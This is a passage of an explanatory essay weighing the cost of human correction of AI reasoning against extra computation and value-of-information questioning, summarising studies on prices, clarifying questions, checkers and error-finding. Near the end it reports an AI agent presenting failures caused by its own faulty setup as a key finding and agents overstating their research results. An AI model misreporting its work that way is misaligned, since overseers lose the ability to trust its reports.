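The most capable models are not cheap in this sense. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Six runs of the old size on either model would cost about 21 cents, and a reasoning chain of 5,000 tokens would add 20 cents to each run. Models of a given ability have become cheaper since GPT-3, but the price of the best available model has hardly fallen.

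Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how fast the price of AI is falling. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it dropped 13-fold a year, and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given level, but less than 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay in practice.

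Other estimates of the yearly fall in prices, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used posted prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

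List prices can also mislead a buyer comparing two models. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks. The number of reasoning tokens could differ nearly tenfold between runs of the same question on the same model.

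The fixed-score estimate is the relevant one for SingleEq, because the problems haven't changed and a small model can solve them without a long chain of thought. Zhu's result matters more to a firm that gives each new model harder work. That firm must still count machine cost, and its budget could be badly wrong if it relies on list prices.

If we set machine cost to zero and keep the 2023 accuracies, MCS with a vote costs 2.5 cents a problem, all of it for human time. A person working alone still costs 12.5 cents and is slightly less accurate. Cheaper computation has made step correction, previously the expensive option, much cheaper than solving by hand.

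But voting is now free, so the cost of correction should be weighed against what it adds to a vote. On SingleEq, correction added 4.92 points to a vote of five. That works out to about 51 cents per extra right answer at $7.50 an hour, or about $4 at $60 an hour, the wage in the first section's example. Compared with a vote of ten, which would also be free, the figures rise to about $1.56 and $12.50. That comparison puts MCS at a slight disadvantage, because MCS also improves with more samples.

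Trends on the other datasets usually go in the same direction as those on SingleEq, as the appendix says, but the price of an extra right answer varies nearly fortyfold. This table applies the same calculation to other datasets, assuming that 40% of the problems are checked, computation is free and the alternative is a vote of five.

| Dataset | Human time per problem | Points gained over the vote | Cost per extra right answer at $60 an hour |
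|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 7.2 s | 24.00 | $0.50 |
| SingleEq | 12 s | 4.92 | $4.07 |
| GSM8K | 18 s | 4.07 | $7.37 |
| AQuA | 24.8 s | 3.15 | $13.12 |
| StrategyQA | 9.6 s | 0.83 | $19.28 |
| Coinflip | 14.4 s | 0 | no gain at any price |

How much to spend on an answer depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. Spending $19 is reasonable if a wrong answer would send an engineer the wrong part, but 50 cents is too much for a quiz that nobody marks.

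### What current models leave to correct

These costs all depend on the error rates of a 2022 model. Vendrow and colleagues found two mistakes by 24 newer models on SingleEq, or one in 1,200 answers, so the gain from human correction almost disappears. Small models did almost as well as large ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a predecessor of Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes.

Suppose MCS still sent 40% of the problems to a person, and that the person saw every wrong answer, corrected it and changed no right answers. Each correction would take four hours of checking and cost $30 at $7.50 an hour or $240 at $60 an hour, about sixty times the earlier figures. The person would read about 480 chains to find one that was wrong, and making one right answer wrong in the process would cancel the gain.

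Most of the apparent mistakes would come from flawed questions rather than from the model. Vendrow and colleagues traced 93% of the errors on the original SingleEq questions to such flaws, along with 77% on SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, and 48% on GSM8K.

There is a little more to correct on GSM8K, where the 24 models averaged 5.2 mistakes on 274 cleaned questions, an error rate of 1.9%. If checkers paid $60 an hour fixed every mistake, each corrected answer would cost about $16. If they fixed only about 17% of mistakes, as Cai and colleagues' checkers did, it would cost more than $90, even if they never made a right answer wrong. The best models made only one mistake each, which raises the cost to about $82 if checkers fix every mistake and nearly $500 if they fix 17%.

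Harder school mathematics doesn't restore much of the gain. Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a leaderboard for a test of algebra, probability and trigonometry, stopped adding new models because scores had levelled off near the top. The leading model had reached 96.4% by January 2026.

Much of the waste in these examples comes from sending a person a fixed 40% of the problems. If the system sent only the problems on which samples disagreed, the person would have less to check as disagreements became rarer. If about half of the answers in that group were still wrong, as in 2023, and the person repaired all of them, each repair would take two 30-second checks. At $60 an hour, a repair would cost $1 instead of $240, entirely because of which problems the person sees.

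## The case for asking only when the answer is worth its cost

A fixed quota, such as the top 40% in MCS, takes up a person's time whether or not the help would change anything. Supporters of a decision-theoretic approach would drop the quota and weigh the expected benefit of each request against the burden it imposes, much as a doctor does before ordering a medical test.

Whether an agent should ask depends on the consequences of a wrong guess as well as on its confidence. Suppose an agent booking a taxi is only 50% confident about which of two airport terminals its user needs, but both terminals share one drop-off point. It has no need to ask, because the answer wouldn't change the booking. Another agent is 99% sure which of two accounts should receive a $50,000 payment. If money sent to the wrong account can't be recovered, the remaining 1% of doubt means an average loss of $500, which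 is enough to justify a ten-second question.

### Howard's clairvoyant and Horvitz's calendar

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, worked out how to calculate the value of information in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The standard theory of information, which Claude Shannon developed for communications, uses only probabilities, but a decision maker also has to consider the consequences. Howard objected that the theory gives the same weight to losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely.

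Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2 (in millions of dollars, say). If the company knows only these ranges, its best bid is 1.25 and its expected profit is 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal either number. Learning the rival's bid adds 27/96 to the expected profit, but learning the company's own cost adds only 1/96. Although the rival's bid has only twice the range of the cost, knowing it is much more useful because the company can then bid just below the rival or stay out.

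No real informant can do better than a clairvoyant, so these figures are upper limits. The company shouldn't pay cost accountants more than 1/96, however uncertain it is about its costs.

The value of information is an average over the possible answers. In a follow-up paper, Howard calculated how often learning the cost would change the company's profit. It would leave the profit unchanged with probability 19/32, lower it with probability 7/32, and raise it with probability 6/32. A question can therefore be worth asking even if the answer usually changes nothing, and one wasted question is poor evidence that a system asks badly.

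In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software that interrupts its user. His program, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then filled in an appointment, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

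These invented values show how the choice works:

| | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in an appointment | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 78%, and act if it is higher. An unwanted question does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else. Lowering the value of an unwanted question from 0.7 to 0.5 narrows the range for asking to between 45% and 71%. The program then does nothing in some cases where it would have asked, and acts without asking in others.

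### The value of a question

The same comparison can put a price on a particular question. Dong and colleagues define four quantities, where θ is one possible truth about what the user wants, b(θ) is the system's belief in it, and U(θ, a) is the value of taking action a if θ is true:

- The expected utility of an action is **EU(a) = Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)**, summed over the possible truths.
- The value of acting now, **V(b)**, is the expected utility of the best action under the current beliefs.
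- The expected value after asking question q is **Σ p(y)·V(b_y)**, summed over the possible answers y, where p(y) is the chance of each answer and b_y is what the system would believe after hearing it.
- The net value of information is the expected value after the answer, minus the value of acting now, minus the cost c of asking.

Suppose a model is calculating what a borrower owes, and one step depends on whether "5% interest" means compound or simple interest. The model gives compound interest a probability of 0.7 and simple interest 0.3. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. If the model acts without asking, it should choose compound interest, for an expected 7 points.

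A person who always knows the answer would raise the expected score from 7 points to 10, so the question is worth 3 points. If the person is right 90% of the time, they will answer "compound" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. That answer would raise the model's probability for compound interest to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. The table gives the results for three levels of reliability.

| Person is right | Belief in "compound" after hearing it | Belief in "simple" after hearing it | Expected points | Value of asking |
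|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 95% | 79% | 9 | 2 |
| 70% | 84% | 50% | 7 | 0 |

The last person's answer shifts the model's beliefs but is worth nothing, because if they say "simple", the model is left at exactly 50–50 and has no reason to change its choice. In a two-way choice like this, a person is worth asking only if they are right more often than the model would be alone. This condition is harder to meet as models improve, since a model that is rightly 95% sure gains nothing from a person who is right 90% of the time.

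The break-even condition gives the same values. With p = 0.3, r = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the gain is 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 points. The two calculations differ only when the person is less reliable. If the person is right 60% of the time, the break-even condition shows a loss of 1 point, because it assumes that the model always follows the person's answer. A model that weighs the answer against its own beliefs would ignore it and lose only the cost of asking.

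### From formula to algorithm

Dong and colleagues built a procedure that applies these formulas without any extra training. At each turn, the language model does the following:

1. It writes a few candidate questions, such as five yes-or-no questions in a guessing game.
2. It predicts how the user would reply to each question under each possible truth.
3. It updates its beliefs as if each reply had arrived, and finds the value of the best action in each case.
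4. It averages those values, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or commits to an action if no question has a positive one.

Once the user replies, the model updates its beliefs and starts again. It asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, because open-ended questions have too many possible replies to simulate.

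The researchers tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks. The first was a version of Twenty Questions in which the model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In the second, the model saw a traveller's five previous flight choices and had to predict the next from three options. The third was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the request. In the rival methods, the model asked no questions, asked a fixed number, decided for itself when to stop, or kept asking until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

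Two games show how the stakes affect when the model stops asking questions. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 points. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions, when it estimated that another was worth no more than the penalty, and correctly guessed an alpaca with 55% confidence. A method with a 90% confidence threshold asked nine more questions and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold method stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The new method estimated that another question at that point was still worth 0.70 points, so it continued and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

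### Checking the headline results

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points in "high-cost settings". They highlight a score of 14.14 against 11.49 in Twenty Questions with GPT-4.1, at a cost of 0.01 per question. The published figures are consistent with a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, which has a maximum of 20 before question costs.

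The best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Asking as many questions as the rules allowed scored 14.40, slightly more than the new method. Choosing questions carefully gains little when they cost almost nothing. At a cost of 0.05, the new method outscored all the others, with 9.07 points against 8.30.

The 1.36-point lead comes from a separate test of Gemini on the same game, with five different costs:

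| Cost per question | Best rival | Rival's score | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The largest lead is at the middle cost, and the method loses at the two highest. The negative score in the last row is a particularly bad sign. With accurate estimates, the method should on average do at least as well as asking nothing, because it asks only when the estimated value of an answer exceeds its cost. The score suggests that the model overestimated what the answers would be worth. The paper's appendix also gives different scores for the same model, game and cost as the 1.36-point lead. There the new method leads by only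 0.26 points, 4.05 to 3.79.

The paper doesn't list its 20 conditions. Its tables cover 15 different ones, and the new method scores below the best rival in five of them, though two of those gaps, both on the shopping task, are only 0.01 or 0.02 points. The comparison also puts the method at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best rival setting for each task and cost after seeing the scores, which a developer couldn't do in advance. The results support a weaker claim, that one procedure can do about as well as a range of carefully tuned ones when the cost of a question is low or moderate.

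A later paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), tested a similar method on household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied about half of the preferences, about as many as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh of the questions. The paper also compared it, on ambiguous factual questions, with methods that ask to reduce uncertainty, regardless of the effect on the final answer. Those methods were nearly as accurate with GPT-5.4-mini but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

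### Models left to judge for themselves

A capable model may ask too often if a developer simply tells it to ask when it is worth it, instead of using the formulas. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. A right answer earned 1 point. In the condition with the largest penalty, a model lost at least 1.5 points for consulting the expert, so it scored lower with a correct expert answer than with a wrong answer of its own. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases.

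The models also barely responded to the expert's reliability. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, they should have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

The models could read the numbers and tell which was larger, but they were bad at combining them. Given the accuracies and costs, they picked the better action 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 83% to nearly 100% when the prompt supplied both expected scores. It seems better to do this calculation outside the model. On trivia questions with another model as the expert, an external rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions.

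In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. A program calculated whether each fact would change the best plan. In a candy-blending task, the recorded prices of maltose and glucose syrup were out of date. Both corrections lowered the achievable profit, but only the price of maltose changed the best blend. Asking about glucose syrup was worth nothing because no change of plan could avoid the loss from its new price.

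The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant facts that sounded similar. On the larger tasks, this small preference for relevant facts disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of them despite asking about 11 questions per task.

### Whose beliefs, and at what price

Critics point out that the beliefs in the formula come from the model whose judgement is in doubt. If the model in the interest example had given compound interest a probability of 98% when 70% was justified, it would have valued a perfect answer at 0.2 points instead of 3, and wouldn't have asked if the question cost 1 point. The repeated mistakes that defeat diversity entropy would also defeat this approach, because a model that is sure of a wrong answer would calculate that checking it has no value.

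Better confidence estimates would help, but even crude ones can be useful. You et al. replaced the confidence estimate for each question with the model's average accuracy, and their external rule scored about the same. With that average, the rule makes the same decision for every question at a given price, so the gain came from refusing overpriced help and accepting cheap help, not from spotting wrong answers.

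Looking only one question ahead can also make a system stop too early. Suppose an agent must decide whether to convert a file before sending it, and the sender and the receiver each use one of two formats with equal probability. The two answers together settle the decision, but either one alone leaves it at 50–50 and so has no value by itself. An agent that looks only one question ahead will therefore never ask the first question. Howard found a milder version of this effect, in which learning both the company's cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, but the values of learning each alone add up to only 28/96.

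This also happens in realistic tasks. In a ride-scheduling problem from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on rides had no effect on the best plan if it was the only missing fact, but it did once the other missing facts were known. In the simplest cases, the agent can avoid the problem by asking for both facts in one message. The general solution is to look further ahead, but the number of cases to evaluate grows quickly. With five candidate questions and two possible replies to each, there are 10 cases for one step, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that their method is short-sighted for this reason.

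Someone also has to choose the cost of a question, even though Dong and colleagues call their method "parameter-free". This choice matters in their own results. As the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the best rival policy changed from asking until 90% confident to asking nothing. They assign the same cost to every question, whether the user is idle or busy, and acknowledge that this is a simplification.

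Supporters can reply that a confidence threshold also implies a cost of asking, but leaves it unstated. Users can at least understand and dispute a stated cost. LookOut let users assign values to the outcomes or set the thresholds directly. It could also learn from a user's habits how long to wait before offering help.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what happens if the agent doesn't ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let their system rely on the user to correct a wrong action afterwards. In the interest example, suppose a question takes off 1 point and a correction takes off 2, and the user always knows the answer. Asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9 points. Acting first gives an average of 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4 points, because only 30% of the actions need correcting. Acting first is better unless the mistake is hard to undo or the user might miss it. In their tests with simulated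 users and a small Llama model, only their method needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct it afterwards.

Real users may be less helpful than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If 43% of corrections in the interest example needed a second exchange with the same point deduction, the score for acting first would fall to about 9.1 points, barely above the score for asking.

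### Missing facts and faulty steps

The evidence has a larger gap on correcting reasoning. Dong and colleagues, like Nguyen-Hien and Tang, mostly tested tasks that call for clarification, where the person doesn't have to find a mistake.

The formula also applies to corrections if it includes the chance that they succeed. With the first section's invented rates, r was 0.567 and d was 0.02. With the same 30% chance of error and 10 points for a right answer, asking for a correction is worth 0.3 × 0.567 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.02 × 10, or about 1.6 points, compared with 3 for a perfect clarification. A system that values the two equally will ask people to check its reasoning too often.

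The experiments by You and colleagues are closer to this situation, since their questions had right answers that the models could have found and their expert could be wrong. But the expert supplied a whole answer instead of reading a chain of reasoning and correcting a line in it.

### Corrections that pay more than once

So far, each answer has helped with only one decision. If the system stores a correction and uses it again, the same request can pay for itself several times over. Let g be the gain from the answer on the current task, n the number of later tasks in which the same doubt would arise, and s the chance that the stored answer is available and still fits. The request is then worthwhile if

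**g·(1 + n·s) > c**

Asking the person who was right 90% of the time would gain 2 points on the interest question but lose 5, so it isn't worth doing for that question alone. But if the same phrase will appear in four later loan calculations, and the stored answer has a 50% chance of fitting each one, the expected gain is 2 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 6 points, and the model should ask.

Robotics researchers have built systems around this idea. In interactive imitation learning, a person takes over when a robot needs help, and the robot then trains to copy what the person did, so each correction can prevent later mistakes. According to a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), a robot using one such method, *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), requests help if its chance of completing the task looks low, or if several versions of its control program produce different actions, which is a sign that the situation is new. A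 request in a new situation may be worthwhile even if the robot would have managed alone, because of what it learns for next time. The method's developers found that it reduced the burden on the human supervisor in tests in simulation and on a physical robot that routed cables.

A language model can reuse answers without retraining if the developer puts them in its prompt. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their system the preferences of earlier users as examples, the share of new users' preferences it satisfied rose from 49.5% to 56.0%, which was about 6 percentage points higher than the share satisfied by always asking.

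But a stored mistake also repeats. *Physical AI* notes that collecting corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. Even an accurate correction can go out of date. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, the records still list a carer for nursing checks after their certificate has lapsed. As a stored answer ages, s falls, and at some point it is worth asking again.

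## The case for using more computation instead of human time

A system can retry a problem before asking a person for help. A few more runs of a small model cost a fraction of a cent, while the three minutes of attention in the first section's example cost $3, and computation keeps getting cheaper relative to human time. The system can also do forty runs at once, at any hour. People who favour computation conclude that a system should sample several chains of reasoning, check them, retry the failures, and ask a person only about the problems that remain.

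If they are right, a human correction should be compared with the best automatic alternative, which for MCS was a free vote. In the break-even condition, p should then be the chance that the answer is still wrong after inexpensive automatic methods have been tried. Suppose a single run is wrong 20% of the time, and voting and checking reduce that to 8%. With the first section's invented figures, the value a right answer must have for asking a person to be worth the cost rises from about $31 to $111. If the remaining errors are also harder to repair, so that r drops from 0.567 to 0.3, the threshold is about $536.

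Computation isn't always cheap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to pay for about 380 hours of human work at $60 an hour. The case for using computation instead of human time is strongest for short problems that a cheap model can attempt many times.

### What a vote can fix

Suppose a problem has two possible answers and a model is right 60% of the time on each independent try. A majority vote of five tries is right if three, four or five of them are right. The chances of those outcomes are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the vote is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single try. With more tries, the vote's accuracy moves toward 100% in the first case and toward 0% in the second.

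| Chance that one sample is right | Vote of 5 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |

These chances are for a single problem, and a model's average score on a test doesn't show them. For example, a model could average 60% on two tests, with a 60% chance of answering each problem correctly on the first, and an 80% chance on two-thirds of the problems and a 20% chance on the rest on the second. A majority vote over five samples would score 68% on the first test and 65% on the second. With enough samples, the first score approaches 100%, but the second can never pass 67% because the wrong answer is more common on a third of the problems.

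A problem belongs in this group when most of the model's chains share an error, such as the same false fact. Adding a second model to the vote helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

Voting can work even when most answers are wrong, if there are many possible answers. A right answer that appears 40% of the time will usually win if the other 60% is split among six wrong ones.

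### Replacing the vote with a checker

If only a minority of chains reach the right answer, it will lose a vote, but a good checker can pick it out. If each chain has a 20% chance of being right, a majority vote of five chains on a two-answer problem gives the right answer only 6% of the time. Ten chains include at least one right answer 89% of the time, and thirty almost always do. With a perfect checker, the system could keep generating chains until one was right.

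Real checkers also let some wrong answers through. Let q be the chance that a chain is right and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong one, and suppose for simplicity that it accepts every right one. If the system samples until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

**q / (q + (1−q)·f)**

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly on 20% of tries, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted answer then has a 71% chance of being correct. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the chance rises to 96%. On a harder problem, where 5% of tries are correct, the same two checkers give 34% and 84%. More retries make it more likely that the checker will accept an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct, so how much human time computation can replace depends on the quality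 of the checker.

One type of checker, a process reward model, is trained to score each step of a chain for soundness. For the egg problem in the first section, it might give the three lines of the faulty chain scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90. Multiplying them gives the whole chain a score of about 0.09. A correct chain whose lines scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 would get 0.92, so the system would keep that one. Unlike diversity entropy, the scores also identify a particular line, so the system can go back and rewrite from there. This method still uses human time, because someone has to mark the bad steps in the chains the scorer learns from, but that work is done once, for training, instead of for every problem.

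A critic model writes objections to another model's answer, and that model then revises it. This suits work with no simple score, such as computer code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviews the code of its coding agent now that Claude writes about 90% of it. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, which no human reviewer could match. But a model reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A critic can always find another objection, so somebody has to decide when to end the review.

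Some of the early enthusiasm for self-correction came from results that relied on the answer key. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that two well-known methods, Reflexion and RCI, used the key to decide when to stop revising. A system that stops as soon as it is right can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, so d in the break-even condition is zero. Without the key, models asked to review their reasoning often made right answers wrong.

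Formal proof checkers come closest to the perfect checker. The model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a program tests every line against fixed rules of logic. A wrong proof has almost no chance of passing, so f is close to zero and retrying is safe even when success is rare. If one attempt in a thousand works, 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, without anyone having to read the failures.

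The guarantee covers only the statement the model wrote down. If the model translates the egg problem as the claim that 16 × 2 × 7 = 224, leaving out the three eggs the woman eats, the checker will accept a proof of it. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, but that may mean reading only one line instead of a long argument. Software tests have a similar gap, since a program can pass every test and fail on a case nobody thought to include.

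### Can models find the faulty step?

Outside formal proofs and testable code, automatic checking depends on a model's ability to notice mistakes. Tyen and colleagues tested this ability separately from the ability to repair mistakes. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. For four of the five kinds, at least three people read each chain and marked the first mistake. These annotators had no special training but agreed almost perfectly.

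The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, 53% of the time when asked about each step in turn. Letting it reason before judging each step lowered its overall score to 43%. The extra reasoning raised accuracy from 65% to 91% on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction.

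Tyen and colleagues suspect that more checks create more chances for a false alarm. For example, a checker that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps will object somewhere in 71% of sound chains of 24 steps, which is about the average length of their bracket puzzles. The problem would be worse in the long chains that reasoning models produce.

For the repair test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake. The model rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and then continued to a new answer. A control test used random locations. The last column in the table shows the result of applying the first section's formula, d/(r + d), to these results.

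| Puzzle | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Harmful if the model is wrong less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% | 32% |
| Shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 24% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | – |
| Brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 27% |

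Giving the model the mistake's true location at least roughly doubled the repair rate, so finding the mistake was clearly a large part of the difficulty. But the paper's title overstates how well models correct mistakes once they know the location, because most wrong answers stayed wrong even then.

The spoiled answers came from chains that had reached the right result despite a mistake, and rewriting the faulty step lost that result. Most of the puzzles had only 45 right answers, so the spoiling rates depend on three to five chains each, though the direction is clear enough. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects puzzle the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

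They also simulated less reliable pointers and found that, for most of the puzzles, repairs outweighed losses once the location was right about 60–70% of the time. GPT-4 located mistakes less accurately than that. They trained a small model to locate mistakes, similar to a process reward model, and it beat a much larger untrained one on four of the five puzzles, but it was right only 6% to 38% of the time. The test was demanding because, for each puzzle, the small model had been trained on the other four.

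A model can have trouble finding mistakes even when it is given a correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on 1,002 wrong solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. With the reference solution, the best model located the first error 64% of the time on the easier set and 50% on the harder one, compared with 55% and 43% without it.

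This was difficult partly because the steps in a correct solution may differ in content and order from those in the faulty one. Most of the models located errors more accurately when they first rewrote the faulty solution, keeping its method but fixing its mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse. Although it could solve the same problems correctly by itself, it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the right final answer.

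Across all the models, success at solving a problem was only weakly related to success at finding the error in someone else's attempt, so improvements in solving may not bring equal improvements in checking. The models also tended to place the error too late when the solver had misunderstood the question. Misunderstood questions were also among the errors that Cai and colleagues' human checkers couldn't fix by editing a step, so automatic checkers and step correction may share this weakness.

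All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do far better on word sorting and school mathematics. The more recent failures come from longer tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Each later step could follow sensibly from the results, and repeating the experiment with the same budget would have produced the same false finding, so somebody had to doubt a result that looked interesting to find the mistake.

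### Where more computation stops helping

Computation cannot supply a preference that the person has not stated. In the earlier loan example, if 70% of the model's chains assume compound interest, a majority vote of 41 chains will choose it more than 99% of the time, but the chance that the lender meant it is still 70%. The vote adds no information about the loan, yet repeated votes would almost always agree, so a system that treats agreement as confidence would be less likely to ask. A checker has the same problem because it needs a criterion for which answer is right.

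Even when the goal is clear, models don't always use their extra attempts well. Epoch AI tests leading models on its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade an employee. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues write that a person must still evaluate the output and fix each mistake. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try.

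*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, in the November round, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A developer can address the first problem by starting several runs. The second is harder to fix, because a critic that favours its own kind of work accepts more wrong answers. If 20% of answers are right (q), raising the share of wrong answers the critic accepts (f) from 10% to 50% cuts the chance that an accepted answer is right from 71% to 33%.

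Spending more on experiments doesn't guarantee progress either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that humans had recently published, in a paper the agents had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which is a reason not to let the agents judge their own results.

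AI companies have strong reasons to replace their researchers' time with computation, which they can get more cheaply than anyone else, but they still use a lot of human help. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. On four- to eight-hour tasks, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the hours are estimates of how long a person would take, though Fortune (2026) describes them as the agents' own working time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that agents are succeeding more often at complex tasks, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

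Google DeepMind's experience is similar. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is not an error rate, because steering includes telling the model what to build as well as catching mistakes. Better checking might reduce the second kind of steering but not the first. The figure also doesn't show how much time people spent, because an engineer who types one sentence of instructions counts the same as one who rewrites half the code.

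## Whether the model follows a corrected step

A person can find a mistake, fix it properly and still get the same wrong answer back. The first section's invented example set the follow rate, the chance that the model then reaches the right answer, at 0.9. Most measured rates are lower, and they depend on how the correction reaches the model. When the model in the egg problem has written 13 × 2 = 25, a person has four options:

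- change 25 to 26 in the chain, delete what follows and let the model continue from there;
- stop the model while it is still reasoning and insert a message with the right figure;
- send the question again together with the edited chain, as MCS does;
- wait for the answer of $175 and point out the mistake in a chat reply.

### What current products allow

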